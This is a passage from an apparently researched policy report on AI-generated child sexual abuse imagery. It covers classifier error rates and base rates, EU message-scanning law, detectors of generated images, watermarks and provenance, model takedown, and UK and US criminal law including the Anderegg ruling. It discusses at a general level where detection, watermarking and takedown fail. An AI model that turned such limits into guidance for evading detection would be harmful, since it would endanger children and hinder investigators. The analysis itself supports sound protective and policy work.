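Outsiders cannot easily tell how good CSAM classifiers are. According to Kale and colleagues, even organisations with access to the material have no shared public benchmark for testing their classifiers. A company can report results on its own test images, but these are hard to compare with another company's results because one set of images may be easier to classify than the other.

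Public evidence is better on half of the task, deciding whether a picture shows a child. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested more than 20 methods on two sets of ordinary pictures from the web. Children appeared in 1,675 of about 10,000 pictures in one set and 237 of about 2,000 in the other. The table gives the method that found the most children in each case.

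| Pictures tested | What the method used | Children found | Other pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| General pictures of people | Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| General pictures of people | Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% |
| Pictures with a detected face | Picture only | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Pictures with a detected face | Picture and caption | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The method that reached 93.9% flagged any picture whose caption contained one of 556 words connected with children, even as part of a longer word, so "brat" would flag a caption about a "celebration". About two-thirds of the pictures it flagged showed no child. The picture-only results are closer to what a messaging service could expect, since people often send photographs without a caption.

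Results depend heavily on the test. Creţu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which the better of two commercial systems found 75.3% of children, and another in which a system found 99%. The second evaluation counted only children in images whose captions contained words such as "children" or "family", and it excluded drawings of children. None of these tests used abuse images, so a specialised CSAM classifier could do much better or worse.

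### Why age is hard to estimate

A program whose age estimates are typically off by two or three years cannot reliably tell 17-year-olds from 19-year-olds. A developer could have it flag everyone who appears to be under 21, which would catch more 17-year-olds but also flag many adults.

Creţu and colleagues note that most research on age estimation uses pictures with clearly visible faces. An abuse image may hide the face or show only part of a body, and an invented person has no true age to estimate. In the IWF's 2023 study, even trained analysts could not always tell children from adults.

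Even a perfect estimate of age would not show whether a picture is abusive. Kale and colleagues mention medical images of children as a difficult case, and many parents have photographs of their children in the bath or on a beach.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Abusive images are rare among uploads, so even a very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the images it flags. Suppose a service checks 10 million images, of which 1,000 (1 in 10,000) are abusive, and its classifier catches 95% of the abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would correctly flag 950 images and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

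The classifier will flag 950 abuse images and miss 50. It will also flag 9,999 lawful images, so only 8.7% of its 10,949 flags will be correct.

The share of flags that are correct is *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*), where *b* is the share of images that are abusive, *c* is the share of abusive images that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of lawful images that it wrongly flags. The table uses the same classifier and a total of 10 million images throughout, but varies the share that are abusive.

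| Abusive images | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95,000 | 9,900 | 91% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 950 | 9,999 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |

The same program could therefore be very useful to police searching a suspect's computer but produce mostly false alarms on a family photo service. Catching 99% of abusive images instead of 95% would raise the share of correct flags in the main example only from 8.7% to 9.0%. Reducing the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to 49%, but the stricter threshold this requires would normally make the classifier miss more abuse.

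A false-positive rate of 0.1% is already hard to achieve. Among the picture-only child detectors that Creţu and colleagues list, those that found the most children also wrongly flagged about 7% to 11% of pictures without children. These rates are not directly comparable to those of a CSAM classifier, which has a different task and can also use signs of sexual content, but they suggest that the example is not too pessimistic.

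Someone then has to look at the flagged images. If reviewers took 28 seconds over each, as the IWF's analysts did, one person would need about 85 hours, or two working weeks, to check the 10,949 flags. A service that handled a billion images a day would produce a hundred times as many flags daily, enough work for more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

Nine out of ten images that these reviewers opened would be lawful, and many would be private. The rest could seriously harm the reviewers, since Kale and colleagues list trauma and post-traumatic stress among the risks of exposure to CSAM. A company could save money by reporting every flagged image without review, but hotlines and police would then have to sort the reports, and innocent users could come under suspicion.

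### Where nobody scans

All of these methods need access to the picture, which no company has when someone runs a downloaded generator at home. A company can use hash matching or a classifier only after the person uploads an image to a service that scans.

The operators of forums for abuse material have no reason to scan. The IWF's analysts can search some of these forums and add what they find to hash lists, but this helps only when someone shares the images on a service that does scan.

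Many messaging services cannot scan pictures on their servers because they use end-to-end encryption. The sender's device scrambles each message, and only the recipient's device can unscramble it. The company cannot read the data it carries, and a hash of the scrambled data will not match a hash of the picture.

Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo voluntarily scan private messages in the EU, according to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. Other companies could do so but do not. The European Commission's representative in recent negotiations said legal uncertainty was keeping some providers from searching at scale across the EU. This is from a leaked German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community.

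### The dispute over encrypted messages

One way to search encrypted services is client-side scanning, which checks a picture on the user's device before the app encrypts it or after it decrypts it. Supporters want to stop offenders from exchanging even known abuse photographs undetected. According to the anoni.net overview, the IWF argued in November 2025 that companies already match known images successfully and that the method protects users' privacy.

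Supporters of scanning in general point to the investigations it starts. EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports that EU governments argued in July 2026 that reports from companies are often the only way to uncover abuse. When the legal basis for voluntary scanning was about to lapse in March, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, expressed grave concern and stressed the material's importance to criminal investigations, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

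Critics of client-side scanning mainly object to putting a scanner on everyone's device. In a 2021 paper cited by anoni.net, cryptography and security researchers argued that this is in practice bulk interception, spread across all those devices. Users cannot tell from a list of hashes which pictures it covers, so a government could demand that material unrelated to child abuse be added. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing* studied one possible misuse, turning such a system into a tool for physical surveillance.

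Better accuracy would not answer this objection, because even a perfectly accurate scanner could be used to search for the wrong things. Scanning for known abuse images may still work even if the objection is right. The two sides disagree mostly about whether laws and technical checks could limit the system to its original purpose.

AI-generated images make the choice harder. Matching known images on a device would find few newly generated ones, so a system meant to find them would need a classifier. The classifier would examine the private photographs of everyone who used the app. Nearly all of those photographs would be lawful, and most of the classifier's flags could be wrong.

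### The state of EU law

EU rules protect the confidentiality of electronic communications, and since December 2020 they have covered messaging and webmail services. From 2021, a temporary exception let companies voluntarily scan for child abuse. It expired on 3 April 2026 because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had not agreed on an extension.

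The EU restored the exception in July, until 3 April 2028. Parliament had earlier wanted judicial control but dropped that demand and asked only that encrypted messages be excluded, according to Telecompaper's *European Parliament wants encrypted comms excluded in new ePrivacy derogation proposal*. Apps such as WhatsApp and Signal therefore remain exempt, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

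One argument for the measure, according to EUbusiness, is that AI caused reports of new material to rise more than 200-fold in three years. This number needs caution because EUbusiness gives no source for it. NCMEC's corrected figures show an 85-fold rise in AI-linked reports between 2023 and 2025, so the claim may be based on the earlier total, which included Amazon's false positives.

The preamble to the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. It calls for the least intrusive technology available and for a way to complain when a company wrongly removes or reports material. Companies should also publish the number and rate of false positives for each technology, first within six months of the regulation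 entering into force and then every January. These reports could supply some of the missing evidence on how well classifiers work in practice.

The EU has been working on a permanent law since the Commission proposed one in May 2022. According to Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, the main disagreement is over Parliament's insistence that companies search only specific users' messages, and only with a judge's permission, which the Council and the Commission oppose. Parliament also wants to limit searches to known material. That would rule out using classifiers to look for new AI images, so companies could find such an image in messages only after a hotline had listed it.

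At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming, meaning attempts by adults to approach children online for sexual abuse. In 2023, the IWF called for EU law to cover unknown images, citing the spread of AI imagery. The German Bar Association argues that such searches are mass surveillance even when they are voluntary. It wants to allow searches only of named suspects, on a judge's order and for known material, according to Reuter.

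By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the permanent law. A document leaked on 1 December has reopened the question. Reuter reports that Ireland, which chairs the Council's negotiations, has proposed that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protect encrypted messages. The Bar Association warns that this could make client-side scanning possible, though the proposal would not require companies to scan.

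The negotiators planned to finish on 8 December, but as of 2 December they still disagreed on important points. If they fail, the temporary rules will continue to allow voluntary scanning of unencrypted messages until April 2028.

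## Can a generated image be told from a photograph, or traced to its model?

A hotline can usually have an abuse image removed without knowing whether it is a photograph or was generated. Police often need to know, because a photograph may show a child who is still in danger. The distinction can also matter in court, since some laws apply only to images of real, identifiable people.

### Finding the child in the picture

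Victim identification means working out who a child in an abuse image is and where that child lives. Europol, the EU's police agency, brings specialists together twice a year to do this work. At one session in 2026, they analysed more than 317 collections of material, sent 204 leads to national authorities and identified 12 children, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed*. Since 2014, these sessions have covered 8,585 collections and led to the identification of 1,190 victims, about one for every seven collections.

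Synthetic images slow this work further. Investigators may spend weeks looking for a child who does not exist, or they may dismiss a real photograph as AI-generated and never look for the child in it. The IWF warns of both errors. The second is much worse, which affects how police can use any method that is sometimes wrong.

Generators also make it harder for police to spot images of new victims. Police keep databases of abuse images they have already examined, so that software can pick out the unfamiliar files on a seized computer. Before AI, an unfamiliar photograph was a fairly good sign of a victim whom police had not yet found. Now it may be one of hundreds of images generated the same day. CameraForensics' *Detecting AI CSAM* (2025), an interview published by a company that sells image-analysis tools to investigators, adds that synthetic files can pollute the databases. British forensic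 services were already stretched, and the College of Policing's *Evolution of AI in child sexual abuse material* warns that real victims could be missed as the material accumulates.

Partly edited photographs complicate the distinction further. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026), the agency's yearly assessment of online crime, groups them as partially synthetic images, but the alteration may be drastic or slight. An offender may have put a real child into an invented scene or, as the IWF has seen, only sharpened an old, blurred abuse image in which everything shown really happened.

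A perfect detector would find traces of AI in all of these pictures, but police would still not know whether anyone had abused the child. Even an invented scene can be a lead, because the offender may be someone in the child's life, as in many of NCMEC's cases. A finding that an image is AI-generated is therefore a poor reason to close a case. The College of Policing makes a similar point about an investigation into cartoon-like material that involved real victims.

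Face recognition can also produce false leads. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which software matched synthetic faces to real people in the generators' training data. When the researchers checked the matches by eye, some were plainly wrong, including a few in which no face was visible. Police who ran face recognition on an image of an invented child could get the name of a real child unconnected to the case.

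### What trained analysts can still see

In 2025, the polished look of early AI images stopped being a dependable sign that an image was generated, and some images seem to be imperfect on purpose. The only irregularity the IWF now reports is minor blurring, which untrained people would struggle to notice. In complicated videos with several people, however, the figures in the background may still have missing eyes or limbs.

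These observations come from analysts' daily work rather than from a test with known answers, so they don't provide an error rate. They probably also make synthetic images seem easier to recognise than they are, because analysts don't notice the ones that fool them.

Sometimes an analyst's only clue that an image is generated is her knowledge of the victim's history, as with a survivor like Olivia. This requires a well-documented case, since an unfamiliar picture of a known victim might also be an old photograph that had not surfaced before. It cannot help with an unidentified child, which is when police most need to know whether the image is a photograph.

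### How automated detectors work

Software can look for differences too small for people to see. Developers build a detector by training a classifier on photographs and generated images, so that it learns the statistical traces that generators leave. For example, many generators enlarge a smaller internal version of the image, which creates unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a detector in *AIGI-26* that makes several such measurements. One step subtracts the average of the three-by-three block around each pixel from that pixel, which removes most of the scene and leaves fine texture. Another shrinks the picture to half its size, enlarges it and subtracts the result from the original, leaving detail that is sensitive to resizing. A third compares the red, green and blue values of each pixel. The detector also uses a Fourier transform,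 which describes a picture as a sum of wave patterns, and measures these patterns in 16 bands from coarse to fine and in four directions.

A neural network combines the measurements into a score between 0 and 1, and the detector classifies the picture as generated if the score is above 0.5. Leaving out any one group of measurements (texture, resizing or colour) cut accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points.

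The method relies on texture more than subject, so a detector trained on lawful pictures might also work on abuse images. But it learns to recognize traces left by the generators in its training data, and a new generator may leave different ones.

### How well detectors do on new images

Ding and colleagues tested this with 126,600 photographs and the same number of images from 26 generators released in 2025 and 2026, 16 of them open. They first tried 15 existing detectors as released. Most were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Several called nearly everything a photograph, so they almost never mislabeled a real photograph but missed almost all the AI images.

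The researchers then retrained the detectors, along with their own, on 5% of the collection and tested them on the rest. Their own was the most accurate, at 88.5%. Its accuracy fell to 69.8% and 68.3% on two collections from other research groups, which included images from generators that were not in its training data. On nine individual generators that were not in its training data, its accuracy ranged from 66% to 82%.

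*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 systems on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that people had shared online, mostly in connection with news events, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Human reviewers confirmed the origin of each AI image from evidence such as its creator's own statement or the original photograph. The systems were ordinary visual detectors, chatbot-style models specialised for image forensics, and general-purpose AI models that accept images.

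| Test | System | AI images caught | Photographs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 recent generators | Most accurate existing detector, as released | 32.6% | 21.9% |
| 26 recent generators | Ding and colleagues' detector, trained on the same generators | 87.3% | 10.3% |
| First outside collection | The same detector | 65.3% | 25.7% |
| Second outside collection | The same detector | 84.0% | 47.4% |
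| Circulating images | Average of 10 visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% |
| Circulating images | Average of 6 forensic models | 38.7% | 17.8% |
| Circulating images | Average of 8 general-purpose models | 51.9% | 5.6% |
| Circulating images | Best general-purpose model | 60.0% | 1.6% |

A detector's published score can therefore be a poor guide to how it will do on other images. One of the visual detectors averaged 95% accuracy on eight other collections and 61% on this one, with AI images and photographs weighted equally. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found a similar problem over time when it tested existing detectors on about 21,700 images from 2023 to 2025, half of them AI-generated. The detectors caught a smaller share of the AI images each year, while their false-alarm rates hardly changed. A police force that bought a detector in 2023 and never updated it might not have noticed the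 decline.

The general-purpose models did best on circulating images, partly because they could use information about public events and clues in the surrounding post. A picture of an unknown child in an unknown bedroom offers little of either. One model correctly rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, partly on the basis that the sign had survived the wildfire in question. Most of the models also did worse when Yu and colleagues cropped away the surrounding post, including its captions.

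Small edits were especially difficult to detect. The collection links 20 edited images to their original photographs. In one, somebody had removed two parked vehicles to make a fire hazard appear to be gone. Most detectors correctly classified the originals as genuine, but they also classified some of the edited versions as genuine. Partly edited photographs also cause police the most trouble.

None of these tests used abuse images, so the rates for CSAM could be better or worse.

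### What these error rates would mean for police

Suppose police have 10,000 abuse images, of which 1% are AI-generated, the share the IWF recorded in 2025. At the rates it achieved on familiar generators, Ding and colleagues' detector would flag 87 of the 100 AI images as AI-generated, but also about 1,020 of the 9,900 photographs. More than nine in ten of the flagged images would be photographs of real children.

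The best general-purpose model would flag 60 AI images and about 155 photographs as AI-generated. That is a large improvement, but anyone who set the flagged files aside would still be ignoring about 155 pictures of real abuse.

As with CSAM classifiers, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common AI-generated images are. If half of the 10,000 were AI-generated, as they might be on a computer seized from someone who makes them, 89% of the first detector's flags would be correct, but it would still flag 515 photographs as AI-generated. Police could reasonably use such a detector to decide which files to examine first, as long as someone eventually examines the rest.

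The same errors make detectors less useful in court. The IWF describes a "deepfake defence", in which a defendant claims that a genuine abuse photograph is AI-generated and shows no identifiable child. It says such arguments are limited so far. A detector that misjudges one photograph in ten would provide weak evidence against this defence. Identifying the child, the room or the camera would provide stronger evidence.

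### Signals that come with the image

A generator can also mark its own pictures so that their origin doesn't have to be guessed. Unlike a detector's estimate, such a mark usually depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator.

The simplest way to trace an image to its model is to read its metadata. According to the IWF, this sometimes lists the model, the software and even the LoRAs used, which is more detail than any detector can offer. LoRA files can also hold metadata, including captions or file names from the training images. But the metadata is only available if the software records it and everyone who handles the file leaves it there, and the IWF says people can often remove it entirely.

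Content credentials are digitally signed records of where a file came from and how it has been edited. They follow C2PA, an open standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. The software that makes a picture attaches the record, and another program can later check whether it still matches the file. The signature makes a false record harder to pass off as genuine, but it doesn't ensure that a picture has a record at all.

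A watermark is a small, often invisible pattern in the picture itself that a matching program can recognise, and it can show which model made the image. The generator's software may add it to the finished picture, or the developer may train the model to produce it. An image can keep its watermark after losing its metadata, but it will only have one if the person running the generator used a version that adds it.

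A company that hosts its image generator can mark images on its own servers, using software its customers don't control. With an open-weight model, the user controls the software and can skip the marking if it is a separate step. A watermark trained into the weights is harder to avoid, but the user can modify the weights too.

Findings conflict on whether watermarks survive fine-tuning, according to Mai and colleagues. This matters because investigators worry most about models that offenders have fine-tuned to produce CSAM. If ordinary fine-tuning damages a watermark, these models might lose it even when nobody tried to remove it.

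Kale and colleagues want developers of open models to prioritize tamper-proof signals. Two of their proposals are still research goals. The first is models whose output would get sharply worse if someone fine-tuned them to stop adding a watermark. The second is "localized provenance", which would mark the parts of a picture that a model had changed. An investigator looking at a partly edited photograph could then see, for example, that the face was generated and the room was not.

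### Tracing an image without the user's help

Some detectors, like the one Cui and colleagues used, rely on statistical traces in an image to estimate which model made it. This doesn't require anyone's cooperation, but a detector can identify only models it was built to recognize. When someone has altered a model or combined it with add-ons, it may be possible to identify only the model's family.

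A model fingerprint is a compact description of how a model behaves, used to identify the model rather than its images. Ideally, it would stay recognisable after someone changes the model's weights, so investigators could link a specialised model to the one it was built from or recognise an altered copy of a known abusive model. The hashes that platforms use today don't allow this.

Fingerprints are not yet dependable. Mai and colleagues report that later research found an early approach unreliable and easy to defeat. Newer methods compare what two models produce and how their internal layers respond, but nobody has established how well these methods still work after the many changes people make to models. Investigators also need access to the suspect model, which they may not have if they have found only a picture.

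### What a surviving signal can prove

A missing signal proves very little. A picture without a watermark or credentials could come from a camera, from a generator that adds no marks, or from one whose marks have been lost. A signal that survives can be strong evidence, though it may establish something narrower than what police want to know.

Mai and colleagues give the example of a watermarked image on a seized computer. The watermark shows which model made the image, which can help police decide whether the suspect created it or downloaded it. The case for creation is much stronger if the computer also contains that model, the suspect's prompts, and files saved at the right times. The watermark alone would not be enough, because everyone who runs a popular model may produce images with the same mark. Metadata that names a rare LoRA found on the same computer would further narrow down who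 could have made the image.

Developers can also search for their own watermark in pictures that people share, which would give them some idea of how often their model is used to make abuse imagery. But companies have labelled far fewer AI files in their CyberTipline reports than NCMEC's staff have, so even signals that survive may not always reach the people who need them.

A surviving signal helps most with identifying victims when it covers the whole picture. If credentials show that a model generated the image from text, police can stop looking for the room it depicts, but they still have to consider whether the model was trained on images of a real child. If the credentials show only that someone edited a photograph with AI, the child and the abuse may both be real, and the search should continue.

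## What can takedown and prosecution reach once the weights are public?

Authorities can remove only the images and models that someone hosts online, and can prosecute only people whom police have found. They can't reach a model on a home computer until its user shares something or becomes a suspect for another reason. Governments can still make it a crime to create or keep these images and models.

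### From a report to removal

Once a hotline analyst has judged a reported image illegal, the hotline works out which company hosts it and in which country. If the host is in the hotline's own country, the hotline sends it a notice asking for removal. Otherwise, it usually passes the report to a partner hotline in the host's country. While the page is up, the IWF can put its address on a list that internet companies use to block access. The image's hash goes on a separate list, which participating services use to stop the image from being uploaded again.

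Few hosts publish how long removal takes. Amazon's average of 1.22 days in 2025 is for reports from hotlines, which companies have good reason to trust. Adults who report fake images of themselves may wait much longer. For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024), Li Qiwei and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images of invented women on X, then reported 25 as copyright infringements and 25 as non-consensual nudity. X removed all the images reported for copyright within 25 hours, but none of the others in more than three weeks.

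The test was small and covered one platform, but the pictures in the two groups were alike, so the type of complaint probably explains the difference in results. In the United States, a platform that ignores a valid copyright notice risks liability for the infringement, while no federal law at the time set a deadline for removing intimate images.

### The 48-hour rule in the United States

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), including AI-generated fakes. Its requirements for platforms took effect on 19 May 2026. According to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026), platforms must give victims a way to request removal, and must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request.

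According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty applies to websites, apps and other online services that provide a forum for user-generated content. It covers images of identifiable children as well as adults. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, can seek up to $53,088 for each violation. A platform that ignored 100 valid requests could face a penalty of about $5.3 million.

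Victims can complain through an FTC website if an image is still up after 48 hours or if a platform offers no way to request removal, according to the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). In May the agency also sent warning letters to 12 nudification sites. It told them to comply immediately, but added that the letter was not a formal finding that they had broken the law. As of early December 2026, no fine under the Act seems to have been published.

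It is too early to tell whether the deadline works. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no drop in activity on deepfake sites after the House of Representatives passed the Act, but their data end in September 2025, eight months before the platform duties began.

The duty also has limits that better enforcement would not remove. It starts with a request, so the victim must know that the image exists and where it is, and must ask each platform separately. It extends only to identical copies, so the victim must make a new request whenever someone generates a new picture. A nudification site that sends a fake only to the customer who ordered it may display nothing for a victim to report.

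### Britain's duties on platforms

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to act even when no victim has made a request. According to Mai and colleagues, social networks, search engines and similar services must take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content, which include both CSAM and NCII. Once a service knows about such content, it must take reasonable steps to remove it. Ofcom counts links to the material as well as the images themselves.

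The words "proportionate" and "reasonable" leave room for argument about how fast a service must act. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 therefore adds a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images, and individuals can be criminally liable for failing to comply, according to Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety*. A briefing by the law firm DWF, *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, lists online takedown processes among the changes already in force.

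Regulations now in force also require certain services to register with the National Crime Agency and report previously unreported child sexual abuse content that they detect, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. Like the American CyberTipline, this system misses images that people make at home.

Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom's investigation of X over Grok was still open nine months after it began. In November 2025 Ofcom fined the operator of one nudification site £50,000 for failing to check users' ages, not for failing to remove images.

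### Removing a model

A repository that hosts image models can delete a model's page and files, close the uploader's account and block uploads of an identical file, but it cannot delete copies people have already downloaded. Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on one repository, where users had downloaded each one more than 400 times on average.

LoRAs are the hardest to remove, and the IWF describes them as highly resilient. They are much smaller than the models they modify, so people can easily store large collections and share them privately.

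A LoRA needs a compatible base model, so withdrawing the base model would in theory disable every add-on made for it. One developer's withdrawal in August 2024 showed why this rarely works. The company deleted an early and very popular open-weight generator from the repository where it had published the model. Eight months earlier, Stanford researchers had reported that the public dataset from which the model's training images came included links to more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images. It is not clear whether the company deleted the model for this reason.

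By then the model had been public for almost two years, and its licence allowed people to redistribute it. Another account soon uploaded a copy to the same repository. The deletion mainly affected programs that fetched the file from the old address, and their developers only had to change the link. Withdrawing the model in the first few days, before many people had downloaded it or built add-ons for it, might have achieved more.

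A repository can remove far more models at once by changing its rules. In May 2025 the repository with the "Celebrity" tag banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that users had moved more than 5,000 of the deleted models to another large repository in an organised effort to preserve them. Volunteers have also built archives of the original site, and Kamachee and colleagues used one of these in their research.

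The count of 5,000 surviving models is a minimum, since it leaves out private collections and smaller sites. The ban still made a difference, because casual users are less likely to come across a model in an archive than on the original site, which had a large audience, a search function and example pictures. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer images people made as a result.

Repositories also struggle to decide which models to remove. Mai and colleagues give the example of a woman who suspects from a model's name and description that someone trained it to make intimate images of her. A social network can compare a reported picture with its other uploads, but there is no equivalent check for models of a particular person. The repository could generate some pictures and compare them with her photograph, but this might create new intimate images of her. Some research suggests that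 software could compare a photograph directly with the weights of a LoRA, but no one has turned this into a dependable takedown system.

### Which acts are crimes

Removal laws apply to companies, while criminal law can also reach individuals at home. What criminal law covers depends on the country, whether the image shows a child or an adult, and what the person did. This table is based on Mai and colleagues' comparison of England and Wales with US federal law.

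| | CSAM, England and Wales | CSAM, US federal law | NCII, England and Wales | NCII, US federal law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making an image | Crime | Crime | Crime | No offence |
| Possessing an image | Crime | Crime in some cases | No offence | No offence |
| Distributing an image | Crime | Crime | Crime | Crime |
| Making a specialised tool | New offence | No offence | Crime | No offence |
| Possessing instructions | Crime | No offence | No offence | No offence |

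The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the British offence of making fake intimate images of adults into force on 6 February 2026, together with an offence of asking someone else to make one. The second offence matters because many people ask others to make the images. Cui and colleagues counted nearly 17,000 requests on one message board in six weeks.

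Britain made it an offence in 2015 to possess written guidance on sexually abusing children, but the offence did not cover guidance on making pseudo-photographs, the legal category for most realistic AI images. According to the Home Office's factsheet, the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extends the offence to guidance on making pseudo-photographs and prohibited images. It also makes it an offence to run or moderate an online service with the intention of facilitating child sexual abuse.

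### The British offence on image generators

AI CSAM was already illegal in Britain, but models specialised to produce it were not. According to the factsheet, the IWF found an anonymous webpage with links to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims, and offenders make significant profits by selling such models.

Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes this gap by making it an offence to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or for helping to create them. Possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing is also an offence. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which is wide enough to cover a LoRA. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

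The words "for use for" make the offence depend on a model's purpose. Many general-purpose generators can produce abuse images, but their developers did not make them for that purpose. The Home Office says the offence will not criminalise AI developers and is aimed at people who optimise models to produce CSAM. An offence based on capability would have criminalised many people who own an ordinary open-weight generator, including those who have never misused it. However, the narrower wording puts little pressure on developers to make their models safer before release.

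People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they can prove that they did not know what it was and had no reason to suspect it. Someone who received one without asking for it has a defence to a possession charge if they did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The intelligence agencies, Ofcom and people preventing or investigating crime also have defences.

A company that stores users' files does not commit the offence if it did not know that a file was such a generator and promptly removed it once it found out. This gives police and hotlines a way to get models taken down, because a repository that keeps one after a credible warning risks prosecution. If a company commits the offence with a director's consent, the director is guilty too. The offence also covers acts abroad by British nationals and companies, but not a foreign repository with no connection to Britain.

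In late July 2026, the official text still marked section 72 as not in force. DWF's list of changes already in force mentions "image generators", but under the heading of intimate images, so it probably refers to the separate offence on tools for making fake nudes of adults. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created that offence, and the Home Office published guidance on it for police in October.

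### Proving what a model was made for

An offence based on purpose is much easier to prove when the model comes with other evidence, such as a seller's advertisement for it on an abuse forum, or the training pictures and prompts on a suspect's computer. According to Mai and colleagues, the difficult case is a seized device that holds a generator but no prompts or finished images. As of November 2026, they knew of no prosecutions under the British or US generator laws that could show how courts will handle this.

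Investigators can't simply treat the model as a collection of images, because they can rarely recover a training picture from its weights. British and American guidance counts data that can be converted into a picture as equivalent to the picture, which stops people from avoiding the law by storing images in a zip file, but unzipping that file restores the exact original.

Showing that the maker trained the model on abuse images would be strong evidence of purpose. Tests called membership inference attacks estimate whether a particular picture was in a model's training data, typically by checking whether the model handles it better than similar pictures it was not trained on. Mai and colleagues report that existing tests make too many errors for use in court. At a false-positive rate of 1%, checking a model against 10,000 known abuse images would produce about 100 false matches even if its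 maker had used none of them.

Tests for whether a picture was in a model's training data work better on small models trained heavily on a few pictures, which is how people often make LoRAs for CSAM and NCII. But investigators need to know which picture to look for. A related method can test whether the training data included any pictures of a particular person. In many cases this still would not be enough, because an innocent model of a celebrity would also test positive. Prosecutors would need to show that the maker combined that person's likeness with sexual images, and no established test can show this.

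Investigators could also test what the model does, either by measuring how readily it produces abuse images compared with other pictures or by checking whether it can do something harmful that the original model could not. The second test fits the idea of a model "adapted" for abuse quite well. But both tests normally require someone to generate illegal images, and both are harder to apply when a suspect has several models that are harmful only in combination.

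Even a perfect measurement would show only what the model can do or what it does most readily, and a court would have to infer the maker's purpose from that. The inference is strong for a LoRA that produces almost nothing except abuse images, but much weaker for a model of adult pornography that can also produce them because its maker was careless.

### The EU's directive and its AI Act ban

The EU is trying to create a similar offence. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) described a proposed revision of the EU's directive on child sexual abuse that would require member states to criminalise creating, fine-tuning, possessing, distributing or offering AI models designed to produce CSAM. Parliament and the member states' governments were negotiating the text at the time. In October the IWF was still urging the EU to act.

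The ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 is part of the AI Act, which mainly regulates companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally. The directive is still needed, because dealing with people who train models at home and swap them with others is usually a matter for criminal law.

### What the US Constitution allows

The main obstacle in the United States is the First Amendment. The Supreme Court's 2002 ruling on wholly synthetic images, *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, still let prosecutors act against obscene ones, and Congress made this route explicit in the PROTECT Act of 2003.

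The legal test for obscenity comes from a 1973 case and has three parts. An average person applying community standards must find that the work appeals to a "prurient" (roughly, unhealthy or shameful) interest in sex. The work must show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way. It must also lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. A jury would probably find most realistic images of child abuse obscene, but the decision depends on context and no classifier can make it.

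The obscenity statute does not require the child to exist, so prosecutors who use it don't have to prove whether an image is a photograph or came from a generator. But a 1969 ruling, *Stanley v. Georgia*, gives people the right to possess obscene material in their own homes.

The courts applied that right to AI images in the case of Steven Anderegg, a software engineer in Wisconsin. Prosecutors accuse him of using an open-weight generator on his laptop to make realistic sexual images of young children and of sending some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. The government accepts that the images do not depict real children.

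The trial judge dismissed the possession charge and let the other three stand. The government appealed, and on 25 August 2026 the Seventh Circuit federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Anderegg* (2026). The three judges were unanimous, according to PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM*.

The court's reasoning combines three Supreme Court decisions. *Stanley* protects the possession of obscene material at home. *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) made an exception for CSAM that shows actual children. In 2002 the Supreme Court rejected the main arguments for treating virtual images the same way, including the claims that they encourage abusers and make it harder to prosecute people who abuse real children. Obscene images of invented children therefore fall under the general rule in *Stanley*.

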